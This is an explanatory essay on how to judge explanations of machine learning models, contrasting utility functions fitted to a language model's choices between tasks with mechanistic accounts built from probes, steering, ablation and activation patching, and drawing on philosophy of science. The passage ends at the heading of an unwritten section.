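# What counts as a satisfactory explanation of a machine learning model

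## Two ways to explain what a model does

An explanation of a machine learning model is an account of why the model produces the outputs it does. Researchers in two traditions give such explanations. A decision-theoretic explanation treats the outputs as choices and traces them to preferences, or to beliefs and utilities, much as an economist explains what a household buys. A mechanistic explanation traces the outputs to what each internal part of the network does and how the parts interact.

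Suppose a language model, a network trained to continue text, receives a message with two tasks and an instruction to complete one of them. One task is to write the opening of a short story, and the other is to make a table of five companies. The model writes the story opening, and someone asks why.

One explanation is that the model prefers writing stories to making tables, and would pick the story again if the order of the tasks were swapped. The other is that computations on the words of the two tasks produced a pattern in the network's activations near the end of the message, which later computations turned into the first words of a story.

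Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied this case at scale in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They drew 6,000 tasks from public collections of chat requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. They offered these tasks in pairs to two models with downloadable weights, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, and looked inside the networks for what produced the choices.

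### Preference, utility and belief

In decision theory, a preference is a ranking of two outcomes and does not imply feelings. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a study of the values that language models express, gives the standard definitions. A model's preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, it either ranks one above the other or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. If its preferences over a finite list of outcomes are complete and transitive, there is a utility function U that assigns each outcome a number, such that U(x) > U(y) exactly when the model prefers x to y. Only the order of the numbers matters. If a model prefers stories to tables and tables to legal summaries, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 describe its preferences as well as 100, 2 and 1 do.

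When the outcome is uncertain, the model's choice also depends on its beliefs. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) calls a degree of belief a credence, so a credence of 0.25 in rain is a subjective probability of one in four. Suppose the message describes Task A only as "a writing task", which could mean a story or a legal summary. Let the utilities be 10 for a story, 6 for the table and 2 for a legal summary. With a credence of 0.7 in the story, Task A has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, which is more than 6, so a model that maximises expected utility picks it. With a credence of 0.3, the expected utility falls to 4.4 and the model picks the table. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the story had a utility of 7 instead of 10, the ranking would be the same, but Task A would have an expected utility of only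 5.5 even at the higher credence, and the model would pick the table. Someone who sees only that the model picked the table cannot tell whether a low credence or a low utility led to the choice.

A single choice is poor evidence for a preference. The model may have picked the story because it was a story, because it was the shorter request, or because it came first. Mazeika and colleagues therefore ask for many choices. They describe two states of the world, ask which one the model would prefer, allow only "A" or "B" as a reply, and then repeat the question with the options swapped. A model that always replied "A" would correctly be counted as indifferent between the two states. This method collects stated preferences. Gilg and colleagues also varied the order, but they collected revealed preferences by having each model carry out the task it picked.

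### What a trained network is

A trained network is a long arithmetic procedure with many fixed numbers in it. Training sets these numbers, called weights, and they stay the same from one message to the next. The network splits a message into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way, called activations, differ with every input.

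Most current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer computes something from a token's list of numbers and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds the result to that token's list. This running sum is called the residual stream, and later layers can use whatever earlier layers have added to it. At the end, the network converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token. The choice between the story and the table depends on which opening words get high probabilities.

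Anyone who has the weights can record all of this. In Gemma-3-27B the residual stream holds 5,376 numbers for each token at each of about sixty layers, so a message of 200 tokens produces more than 60 million numbers. Together with the weights, they account for every step from the message to the reply, but a printout of them would not help the person who asked why the model wrote the story. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the computer's memory. A line such as y = x + 5 means nothing until the reader knows what x and y are, and a compiled program has no variable names. The engineer has to work out how the memory divides into variables before asking what any of them stands for. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial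 Neural Networks*, recall that neuroscientists mapped every neuron and connection of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone did not show how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour.

Rerunning the network does not help much either. It gives the choice for any new pair of tasks, but only one pair at a time, and it does not show which property of the tasks determined the choice.

### Finding the parts that matter

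Mechanistic work starts by looking for the variables. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to stand for something. A direction is a fixed weighting of the numbers in a token's list. In the two-task case, a feature might be a direction on which story requests score high and table requests score low. Olah concedes that the term is hard to define. Requiring a feature to be a property people can name excludes anything they have no concept for, while allowing any function of the input includes arbitrary mixtures, such as a detector for cars and cats.

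A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that a researcher proposes as the cause of a behaviour. The circuit for choosing the story would contain the components that carry information from the two task descriptions to the end of the message, and those that turn that information into the opening of a reply. Gilg and colleagues narrowed down the layers and tokens involved but did not trace such a circuit.

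They used four tools that are common in this kind of research. One is a probe, a simple model trained to read some quantity from activations. Their probe took the activations at the end of a task request and predicted the task's utility using a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the utilities fitted to the model's choices at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. A result like this shows that the information is present in the activations, but only an intervention can show whether the network uses it.

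Steering is one such intervention: the researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations and observes how behaviour changes. Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. In Gemma, the probability of choosing the boosted task rose from about 0.01 at the most negative setting to about 0.99 at the most positive, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. In a small pilot on Qwen, where the probe read utilities even better, the same procedure moved the choice by 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) finds a similar gap between reading and steering for concepts such as truthfulness. Among the directions it compares, those best suited to probing steer weakly, in part because they align only loosely (cosines of 0.25 to 0.46) with the direction that the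 behaviour responds to.

Ablation instead replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value to see what is lost. Removing the probe's direction from Gemma's activations, at any layer tested, left the usual choice unchanged in 98 to 99 per cent of pairs. So the model can do without a direction that can push its choice from one task to the other. Oddly, removing a random direction disturbed the choices more. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the computation is spread over many other directions, and that removing a random direction happens to hit some of them. They also allow that removing any single direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to have much effect.

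Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another input. In the two-task case, the researcher runs the message with the tasks in reverse order, copies the activations at the marker that ends the user's message, and pastes them into a run with the original order. If the model now picks the other task, the copied activations encoded the choice. In Gemma, patching any single layer from 28 to 34 switched the task for more than half of the messages, while patching a layer before 24 or from 35 on switched it for almost none. It seems that by layer 35 the later computation has already used the result.

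### Marr's levels

The preference answer and the mechanism answer address different kinds of questions. Researchers usually sort such questions using a scheme from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision and held that an information-processing system must be described at three levels. He and his colleagues illustrate the levels with a supermarket cash register, and they also apply to the choice between two tasks.

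| Level | Question | Cash register | Choice between two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system compute, and why? | It adds prices, since a bill is their sum | It maps a pair of tasks to the one with the higher utility |
| Algorithmic | With what representations and steps? | Decimal digits, added from the right, with carrying | Possibly: score each task, compare the scores, store the winner, start the reply |
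| Implementation | In what parts? | Gears or silicon | The layers, weights and activations of this network |

Decision-theoretic explanation belongs at the computational level. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) puts the axioms of decision theory there, as a description of ideal choice from which a real system may depart. Representation theorems prove that preferences obeying certain axioms amount to maximising expected utility. Chalmers similarly counts the use of these theorems as analysis of behaviour when it doesn't examine the system's internals. His programme of propositional interpretability would find beliefs and desires through the mechanisms.

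But a computational-level explanation must also cover *why* the system computes what it does, which a fitted utility function does not show. Ku and colleagues see the training objective as the natural starting point, which for a language model is at first to predict the next token. That objective affects behaviour. GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but 17 per cent of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. A model could pick Task A for a similar reason, if its training text contained more replies that begin with the first option. A utility function fitted without swapping the order would record this as a preference for whichever task was labelled Task A.

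There is less agreement about where mechanistic explanation belongs. Ku and colleagues assign circuits and activation patching to the implementation level, though they grant that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) places a trained network's representations and algorithms at the algorithmic level and reserves the implementation level for the physical or software medium. An older version of the scheme explains the disagreement fairly well. Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976) listed four levels, including one between algorithm and hardware for the particular mechanisms that carry out an algorithm. A circuit in a network belongs at that intermediate level, so anyone using the three-level scheme has to assign it to either the algorithmic or the implementation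 level.

In practice, an explanation's level depends on what it claims, not on the tool that produced it. "The network scores both tasks and then compares them" is an algorithmic explanation. "These components in layers 17 to 26 do the scoring" is an implementation claim, and it could be false even if the algorithmic explanation is true.

### When the two answers conflict

A cash register adds, and its gears carry the one. Both descriptions are true. Similarly, a utility function and a circuit can both correctly describe the model's choice of the story. He and colleagues state that descriptions at different levels must be consistent, and that any inconsistency needs further investigation.

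The two answers conflict only if they make different predictions. Suppose researchers find that the network always picks the shorter request, and that in every pair offered so far, the story request was shorter. A utility function that ranks stories above tables fits every recorded choice, but it predicts the wrong choice when a long story request is offered beside a short table request. The decision-theoretic account may survive as a preference for short requests, but its original answer to "why the story?" was wrong.

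Position is a harder case. Gilg and colleagues repeated the patching experiment with changes to the receiving message. The patch reversed the choice about 84 per cent of the time when the message contained the same two tasks, and about 31 per cent of the time when it contained two unrelated ones. Some of what the network stores at the end of the message therefore amounts to "take the task in this slot", whatever the task is. This can still fit the preference answer, because a network that compares two tasks and ranks the story higher has to record where the story is, and it could do that by storing the slot number. The preference answer would be undermined if the slot signal stayed the same when the tasks changed places, because then nothing about the tasks could have produced it.

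Whether a mechanistic finding can refute the preference answer also depends on how strong a version of that answer is meant. The modest version is that the model's choices follow a stable ranking. The location and number of the parts involved have no bearing on this, so it isn't refuted by the ablation result, in which the choices survived the loss of the probe's direction. The stronger version is that the network computes how good each task is and that this quantity causes the choice. Failed steering, or an ablation that doesn't change the choices, can count against this version because it is a claim about the network's internals. People easily move from the modest version to the stronger one because the word "prefers" covers both.

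Anyone producing or judging an explanation therefore needs to settle first which behaviour is in question, what it is being compared with, and at what level an answer would help. Fitting a utility function to the model's choices is worthwhile only after that. The next steps are to assess how much the fitted beliefs and utilities explain and to test them on behaviour not used in the fitting. A mechanistic explanation similarly starts with a proposed set of parts, which researchers test by intervening on them and, for small enough networks, by proof. Both kinds of explanation then need to be compared with others that fit the same evidence. After that, it makes sense to combine them by looking inside the network for the preferences that the choices suggested, and then to check whether the explanation helps anyone make better decisions.

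## Fixing the question and the standard

"Why did the model write the story?" could be a question about one message or about a general tendency, and these need different answers. If a model picks stories over tables in 90 per cent of pairs of requests, a preference for stories explains that rate. It does not explain why the model picked the table in one of the other pairs, where the story request may have been unusually long.

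### Stating the question

A why-question also implies an alternative. To explain why the model wrote the story instead of making the table, a researcher has to find a difference between the two tasks. The harmlessness of the request is a good explanation of why the model wrote the story instead of refusing, but it doesn't explain why the model chose the story over the table, which was equally harmless. The alternative also determines which experiment is relevant. In Gilg and colleagues' original patching experiment, the messages differed only in the order of the tasks, so the result bears on why the model chose the task in one slot over the task in the other. To find out why it ranks stories above tables, a researcher has to compare messages that contain different tasks.

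A counterfactual explanation may be enough for a single output. *Position* (2026), which proposes a checklist for papers on explainability, describes such explanations as seeking the smallest feasible change to the input that would alter the prediction. An example is "if the story request had been two sentences longer, the model would have made the table". This answers a contrastive question without describing anything inside the network.

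Sometimes the behaviour needs to be defined first. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, discuss attempts to detect lying from a model's activations. Philosophers usually define a lie as a statement that the speaker does not believe to be true. A detector of false statements would also flag those made in jokes, role play and honest mistakes. Williams and colleagues recommend studying behaviour closely before looking for mechanisms, especially edge cases and patterns of failure. In the two-task case, a model that errs mainly when the tasks have similar utilities probably compares them in some way. A model whose errors depend on the slot may be following a simpler rule.

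The question should also specify the inputs and the system. A ranking that holds for chat requests may not hold for harmful ones. The network produces only probabilities, and a larger system samples from them to produce the reply and may also use tools or written reasoning. If the network gives the story's opening a probability of 0.6 and the table's 0.4, an account of the network explains those two probabilities, but not which opening was sampled, since that is random.

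Finally, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and goals. A rough account can be enough for steering a model, but guaranteeing its safety requires a precise one. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) adds that experts need explanations in the concepts of their field, such as the scoring systems doctors use to grade illness.

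With this settled, the original question might become: why does Gemma-3-27B pick the story more often when choosing between a story request and a table request from a given collection, with each pair shown in both orders? And what could a developer change to alter that?

### What philosophers count as an explanation

Philosophers of science disagree about what an explanation is, and each account suggests a test for a claim about a network. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that a scientific explanation is a sound deductive argument whose premises include at least one general law. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a second paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, illustrates the difference between a law and a coincidence. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law, whereas "all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" could be true only by chance.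 In the two-task case, the law would be that the model picks the task with the higher utility. The test is whether this holds for pairs of tasks that nobody has yet offered the model, including pairs designed to disprove it.

A weaker account requires only statistical relevance, meaning that X explains Y if P(Y|X) differs from P(Y). By this standard, shark attacks explain ice cream sales, since hot weather increases both. A successful probe also meets this standard, which is one reason a probe result alone explains little.

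Causal accounts, such as James Woodward's, require that changing the cause would change the effect. Researchers can test this with steering and activation patching, but also by changing the input, for instance by lengthening the story request while keeping its subject the same. Decision-theoretic explanations can therefore pass a causal test without anyone examining the network's internals.

On the mechanistic account, this is still not enough. A mechanism consists of parts, their activities and their organisation, and a full explanation follows the process from start to finish without gaps. A law covers the expansion of a heated metal rod, but the mechanism is that its atoms vibrate harder and move further apart. The corresponding test for a network is to name the component that performs each step and show how its output reaches the next one, which Gilg and colleagues' patching results do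 not do.

Unification is a different kind of merit. An account is better if it explains many phenomena with a few premises or parts, so we can test it on behaviour it was not built to explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of the induction head, a component that helps a language model continue a repeated sequence and appears to be reused across many tasks.

On another view, an explanation is good or bad only as an answer to a particular question. The test is to change the alternative in the question and see whether the answer changes too. If "the model likes stories" is the answer to both "why not the table?" and "why not a refusal?", it is probably not a proper answer to either.

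A utility function can do well on most of these tests but cannot pass the mechanistic one, which circuits are designed for. Circuits often do poorly on unification.

### When an explanation is mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn the mechanistic account into four conditions. The explanation must be model-level, meaning it concerns the network and not the surrounding system. It must be ontic, meaning it refers to real entities. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes but fails this condition because there is no aether. The explanation must also be causal-mechanistic, meaning it gives the steps from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but gives no steps. Finally, the explanation must be falsifiable, meaning some possible observation would count against it.

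A fitted utility function is not a mechanistic explanation under this definition. It can be falsifiable, but it describes no causal chain, and its numbers may not correspond to anything in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not conclude that it is useless, because they use the definition to mark a boundary between fields.

They adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for deciding whether activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and an intervention must be able to make the network misrepresent the property. The probe's direction in Gemma meets the first criterion because it predicts utilities, and the steering result supports the third. The second is in doubt because removing the direction left nearly all choices unchanged.

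Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over a set of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate states it implies at each layer match the model's actual activations there. For example, one network might score two tasks and compare the scores, while another looks up the winner in a memorised list. They could make identical choices, but the explanation "it compares scores" would be explanatorily faithful only to the first.

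This definition is hard to apply to an explanation in words, because such an explanation implies no activations until someone states which numbers correspond to each step. It also cannot be the whole standard. A complete printout of the network's calculations matches the activations perfectly, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that it meets all four conditions but is a poor explanation.

### Is there one correct explanation to find?

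The definition assumes that an explanation has something definite to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the ur-explanation, an ideal account of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They argue for it by analogy with the "no miracles" argument in philosophy, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from true. Networks predict new data well, so their internal states probably correspond to real structure in the world. Likewise, if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations meet Harding's criteria, the explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation.

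The second step is weaker than the first. Ptolemy's epicycles also fitted the observed positions of the planets. *Evaluating Explanations* opens with two published explanations of the same model on the same algorithmic task, which both appeared valid but contradicted each other. In such cases the evidence does not single out one explanation, which is called a failure of identifiability.

Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Their main example is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. The researcher's settings determine whether the list has fewer, broader features or more, narrower ones, and researchers have no principled way to choose between them. Williams and colleagues compare this to biology, where an organ, a cell and an ion channel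 can each be the right unit for some question. They would judge a division by how well it helps researchers understand causes, make predictions and intervene.

The two positions are partly compatible. The calculation a network performs on an input is a fixed fact, and an explanation can be wrong about it. The question determines how finely to divide that calculation. An explanation should therefore state its level of detail and be accurate at that level.

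### The virtues of a good explanation

Several valid explanations may remain. To choose among them, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect "explanatory virtues", properties they regard as signs of truth. They take these from four traditions and give formulas for most of them.

The Bayesian virtues include accuracy, precision and the prior. Accuracy is P(data|E), the probability of the observed data if the explanation E is true. Precision is the expected log-probability of the data under the explanation, and it is high when the predictions are narrow. "Dropped objects fall at 9.8 metres per second squared" is riskier, and so more precise, than "dropped objects fall". The prior is the explanation's probability given background knowledge.

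Co-explanation measures how far an explanation ties observations together. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the joint probability of the observations and the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose a researcher offers a model two tasks in both orders and the model replies "A" each time. One hypothesis is that it always gives the same letter, with either letter equally likely. Under this hypothesis, each reply has a probability of 0.5, and so do the two replies together. The co-explanation is log₂(0.5 / 0.25), or 1 bit. If the model instead picked a letter at random each time, the two replies together would have a probability of 0.25 and the co-explanation would be zero.

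The historian of science Thomas Kuhn also lists accuracy, and adds consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Fruitfulness is the probability an explanation gives to data that were not available when it was devised. Simplicity has at least three measures: the number of entities, the length of the description in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. These measures can give different results. A list of utilities for 6,000 tasks is one function or 6,000 numbers, depending on how one counts. Even 6,000 numbers is far fewer than the roughly 18 million pairs that the tasks form.

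The physicist David Deutsch adds that a good explanation is hard to vary. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the goddess Demeter's sadness while her daughter was in the underworld. That explanation is testable, but replacing Demeter with another goddess would leave its prediction unchanged. Explaining winter by the tilt of the Earth's axis allows no such substitution. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation E as hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of log P(data|E) − k(E), where k measures complexity.

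This gives a way to decide whether to add an exception to a utility function. Suppose the function gives a probability of 0.01 to a choice that the model made, and an exception for one task would raise this to 0.99. The gain is log₂(0.99 / 0.01), about 6.6 bits. Naming one task out of 6,000 takes log₂(6,000), about 12.6 bits, so the exception is not worth adding. If the model had made two such choices on the same task, the gain would be about 13.3 bits, which is barely enough to justify the exception.

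An explanation has the nomological virtue, which comes from Hempel and Oppenheim, when it uses general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find little of this virtue in current circuit research. Such research also scores poorly on unification, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see more of the virtues in compact proofs, which convert an explanation into a guaranteed bound on the model's performance.

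They think the most important virtues for choosing between explanations are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. But they acknowledge that a network may have memorised answers or rely on a collection of unreliable shortcuts. The true explanation is then long, so a short one would be wrong. Simplicity is safest for choosing between explanations that predict equally well.

### Can people understand what networks compute?

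Any mechanistic explanation also depends on an assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to a network's behaviour, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. A network may use concepts that people do not have. People can learn many of these, but some might be alien concepts, which matter to the network's behaviour but which no explanation could convey. Both forms of optimism apply only within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not define. They present optimism as a conjecture, without arguing for it.

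Some of the best evidence for it comes from the image classifier InceptionV1. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how Olah and colleagues found a circuit that detects curves, with around 50,000 parameters spread over five early layers. They generated images that strongly activated each neuron, sorted the neurons into families, and traced the connections back to the input. They also used synthetic images to test whether the neurons responded only to a limited set of curved objects rather than to curves in general, and found that the response did not depend on fill or colour. One researcher then set the weights of a copy by hand, following the explanation, and the copy responded to the same images in much the same way. The algorithm, in which filters build lines and lines build curves, took only a few sentences to describe.

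Kästner and Crook use this case to argue that researchers should coordinate their discoveries as biologists do. Much research on explainable AI produces separate tools for separate situations, such as a list of the input features that influenced one decision. Kästner and Crook illustrate what this misses with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on the apple. Highlighting the label as important does not explain why the model relied on it. Researchers who studied the network more systematically found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which explained the error and made others predictable. Kästner and Crook accept that such work takes considerable resources and that simpler tools are enough for many questions.

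They also reply to the worry that networks may use concepts alien to people. They note that scientists regularly invent concepts for unfamiliar domains, and they see little reason to expect structure in networks that people could never grasp. But the curve detector is a favourable case, because curves are a familiar concept and detecting them in the early layers of an image classifier is very different from a language model's choice between two tasks. In Gemma, the computation behind that choice may be spread over many directions with no obvious names.

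For now, it makes more sense to test optimism about interpretability one behaviour at a time than to accept or reject it in general. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), which sets out a formal theory of interpretability, suggests a way to do this. A user study could refute the claim that a person can predict a model's behaviour on unseen inputs.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it seems coherent and reasonable to its reader. Plausibility is different from faithfulness, but people can easily confuse the two.

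*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and uses the masculine "el doctor". A researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine word and is active whenever the sentence mentions a doctor. The obvious explanation is that the model infers the doctor's gender from the profession, which would be a bias. However, the neuron might respond to male people, as it would in "The doctor is the man", where the masculine is correct. If every doctor in the researcher's data is male and every male is a doctor, the data fit both explanations. If further tests show that the neuron responds to men of any profession and ignores female doctors, the first explanation is false, however convincing it seemed.

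Lee and colleagues propose that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In the translation example, "this neuron detects doctors" is falsifiable because it would be wrong if a female doctor did not activate the neuron. Reproducibility requires the same result across repeated runs and under small changes to the inputs. Both explanations of the neuron could meet that requirement, as Lee and colleagues note, so deciding between them requires testing their different predictions on new kinds of sentence.

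They judge that none of the four families of methods they consider meets all three standards. Probing is reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable and predictive, and sparse autoencoders are not reproducible. Attention maps, which show how strongly a network draws on each earlier token, fail all three. Concept bottleneck models, which base their predictions on concepts that experts have labelled, are falsifiable but not predictive. These are broad judgements about methods, and a particular study may do better or worse.

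*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends that researchers report the details of their interventions and thresholds, and repeat the analysis on a network with shuffled parameters, where a real finding should disappear. It also recommends testing the method on small transformers compiled from a known program, to see whether the method recovers that program.

The same caution applies to decision-theoretic explanations, because a claim such as "the model prefers stories" can also be plausible but false. The table below applies the criteria to both kinds of explanation.

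| Criterion | For a utility function | For a circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Clear question | States the options, their wording and order, and the source of the choices | States the behaviour, the alternative output and the inputs |
| Plausibility | The ranking makes sense to the reader, which is no evidence that it is true | The labels on the parts make sense to the reader, which is no evidence that they are true |
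| Behavioural faithfulness | Gives high probability to the choices the model made | Reproduces the behaviour without the rest of the network |
| Explanatory faithfulness | Required only if the claim is that the network computes these utilities | Each step matches what the network computes at that point |
| Falsifiability | Rules out some choices, such as a reversal when the options swap places | Rules out some results of a specified ablation or patch |
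| Reproducibility | New samples and rewordings give the same ranking | New samples of inputs give the same parts, and shuffled parameters do not |
| Prediction | Holds for options not used in the fitting | Holds for new inputs, including ones on which the model fails |
| Simplicity | A few properties of the options account for the utilities | The circuit has few parts and needs all of them |
| Hard to vary | Has no exceptions that cost more than they explain | Changing the role of any part would spoil the predictions |
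| Unification | The same utilities account for choices in other settings | The same parts account for other behaviours |
| Lawfulness | The choices obey general axioms, such as transitivity | The circuit follows a pattern found in other networks |

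## Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

To fit a utility function, a researcher writes a list of outcomes, asks the model to choose between pairs of them, and looks for a number for each outcome that together reproduce the choices. These numbers must also predict choices between pairs the researcher left out of the fitting. Each of these steps can make a model look more or less coherent than it is.

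### Collecting the choices

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of states of the world, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They usually asked the model about a pair ten times in each order, because its sampled replies vary. Covering all 124,750 pairs would take about 2.5 million replies per model, so they began with a random selection of pairs and fitted provisional utilities. In each later round, they asked about more pairs whose outcomes had close utilities and had appeared in few comparisons, then refitted the utilities.

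The question hides one kind of incoherence because the model may reply only "A" or "B" and cannot answer that the two options are impossible to compare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), if preferences are nothing more than choices and the agent has to choose, its preferences are automatically complete. A full set of answers is therefore no evidence that the model can rank everything on the list.

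Vague descriptions can cause the opposite error. Someone might compare cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by looks, and end up preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The philosopher John Broome would say that if the comparison changes how the person sees a car, the description of the car should include that change. "You receive a horse" may likewise suggest different circumstances to a language model when the alternative is an apartment in New York than when it is ten dollars, so a cycle in the model's choices could come from the vague descriptions.

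### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Coherent choices between outcomes that are certain give only a ranking. To measure how much better one outcome is than another, decision theorists use lotteries, options that lead to different outcomes with stated probabilities. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a representation theorem for preferences over lotteries. A ranking already requires two of its four axioms, completeness and transitivity. The other two, continuity and independence, concern lotteries. Under continuity, if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Under independence, if A is at least as good as B, then a lottery with probability p of A and 1 − p of C is at least as good as one with probability p of B and 1 − p of C.

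An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. This function is unique except for its scale and zero point, so a·u + b represents the same preferences for any positive a and any b, and no other function does.

In the earlier example of the story, the table and the legal summary, we can set the utility of the summary to 0 and that of the story to 1. If the model is indifferent between the table for certain and an even chance of the story or the summary, the table has a utility of 0.5. Multiplying by 8 and adding 2 changes the utilities of the summary, table and story to 2, 6 and 10, which describe the same preferences. Calling the story five times as good as the summary is therefore meaningless, but the table is halfway between them on any permitted scale. A utility of 6 for one model also doesn't mean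 the same as a utility of 6 for another.

Independence is the axiom people most famously break. The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that shows how. In a version with small sums, the first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of $2,500. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. The first answer implies that 0.34·u($2,400) is greater than 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both.

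A researcher who asked these people only about guaranteed amounts would find nothing wrong, because they would all choose $2,500 over $2,400 and $2,400 over nothing. Pairwise choices without lotteries can reveal violations of transitivity, but they cannot test continuity or independence.

### From choice rates to utilities

Without lotteries, a researcher can still estimate the distances between outcomes from how often the model picks one over the other. Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The option with the higher draw wins, so the probability that x beats y is

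P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The fitting procedure looks for the means and variances that best match the observed rates.

Suppose A beats B in 80 per cent of replies, and B beats C in 73 per cent. If the noise in the utility difference has the same standard deviation for every pair, we can set that standard deviation to 1. The gap between A and B is then Φ⁻¹(0.80) = 0.84, and the gap between B and C is Φ⁻¹(0.73) = 0.61. Utilities lie on a line, so the gaps add. The gap between A and C must therefore be 1.45, and A should beat C in about 93 per cent of replies.

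If A beats C only 60 per cent of the time, the fit is wrong, even though the ranking A, B, C is transitive. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since a true rate of 93 per cent would produce 12 or fewer wins in 20 independent replies only about once in 30,000 attempts. Mazeika and colleagues let the variances differ between outcomes, which makes the prediction looser, but under their formula A must still beat C at least 73 per cent of the time, the lower of the other two rates.

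A mixture of rankings could explain the result. Suppose the model's replies follow the ranking A, B, C 60 per cent of the time, C, A, B 20 per cent, B, C, A 13 per cent and C, B, A 7 per cent. Then A beats B 80 per cent of the time, B beats C 73 per cent and A beats C 60 per cent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests for this kind of pattern. If every option has a fixed utility plus equally distributed noise, A must beat C at least as often as the higher of the other two rates. The test compares the observed violations of this rule with those expected from sampling error alone, and rejects the single-utility explanation in nearly all cases. This is strong evidence against equal noise. Some of the violations might still be compatible with unequal variances, which allow the rate for A over C to fall between the other two.

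A mixture of rankings can also make a model look less coherent than it is. Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often: A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. These majority choices form a cycle even though each ranking is transitive. For this reason, *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tests language models against both a single ranking with errors and a mixture of rankings.

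The usual measure of fit does not detect much of this. Mazeika and colleagues score the fitted utilities by whether they predict the more frequent choice on pairs held out of the fitting. On that measure, a prediction of 93 per cent and an observed rate of 60 per cent count as agreement, since both favour A. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports an average held-out accuracy of 0.944 for seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, including countries and animals. The lowest of the 28 results was 0.889. So a single ranking predicts which option a model usually chooses, but the accuracy score does not show that the distances between the utilities are right. Researchers who rely on the distances should also compare predicted and observed rates.

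In a Thurstonian fit, the gap between two options' utilities measures how reliably the model picks one over the other. A model that always picks $10 over $9 would have an enormous gap between their utilities, even though the extra dollar makes little difference. Whether these gaps also predict the model's choices between lotteries is a separate question.

### Coherence and scale

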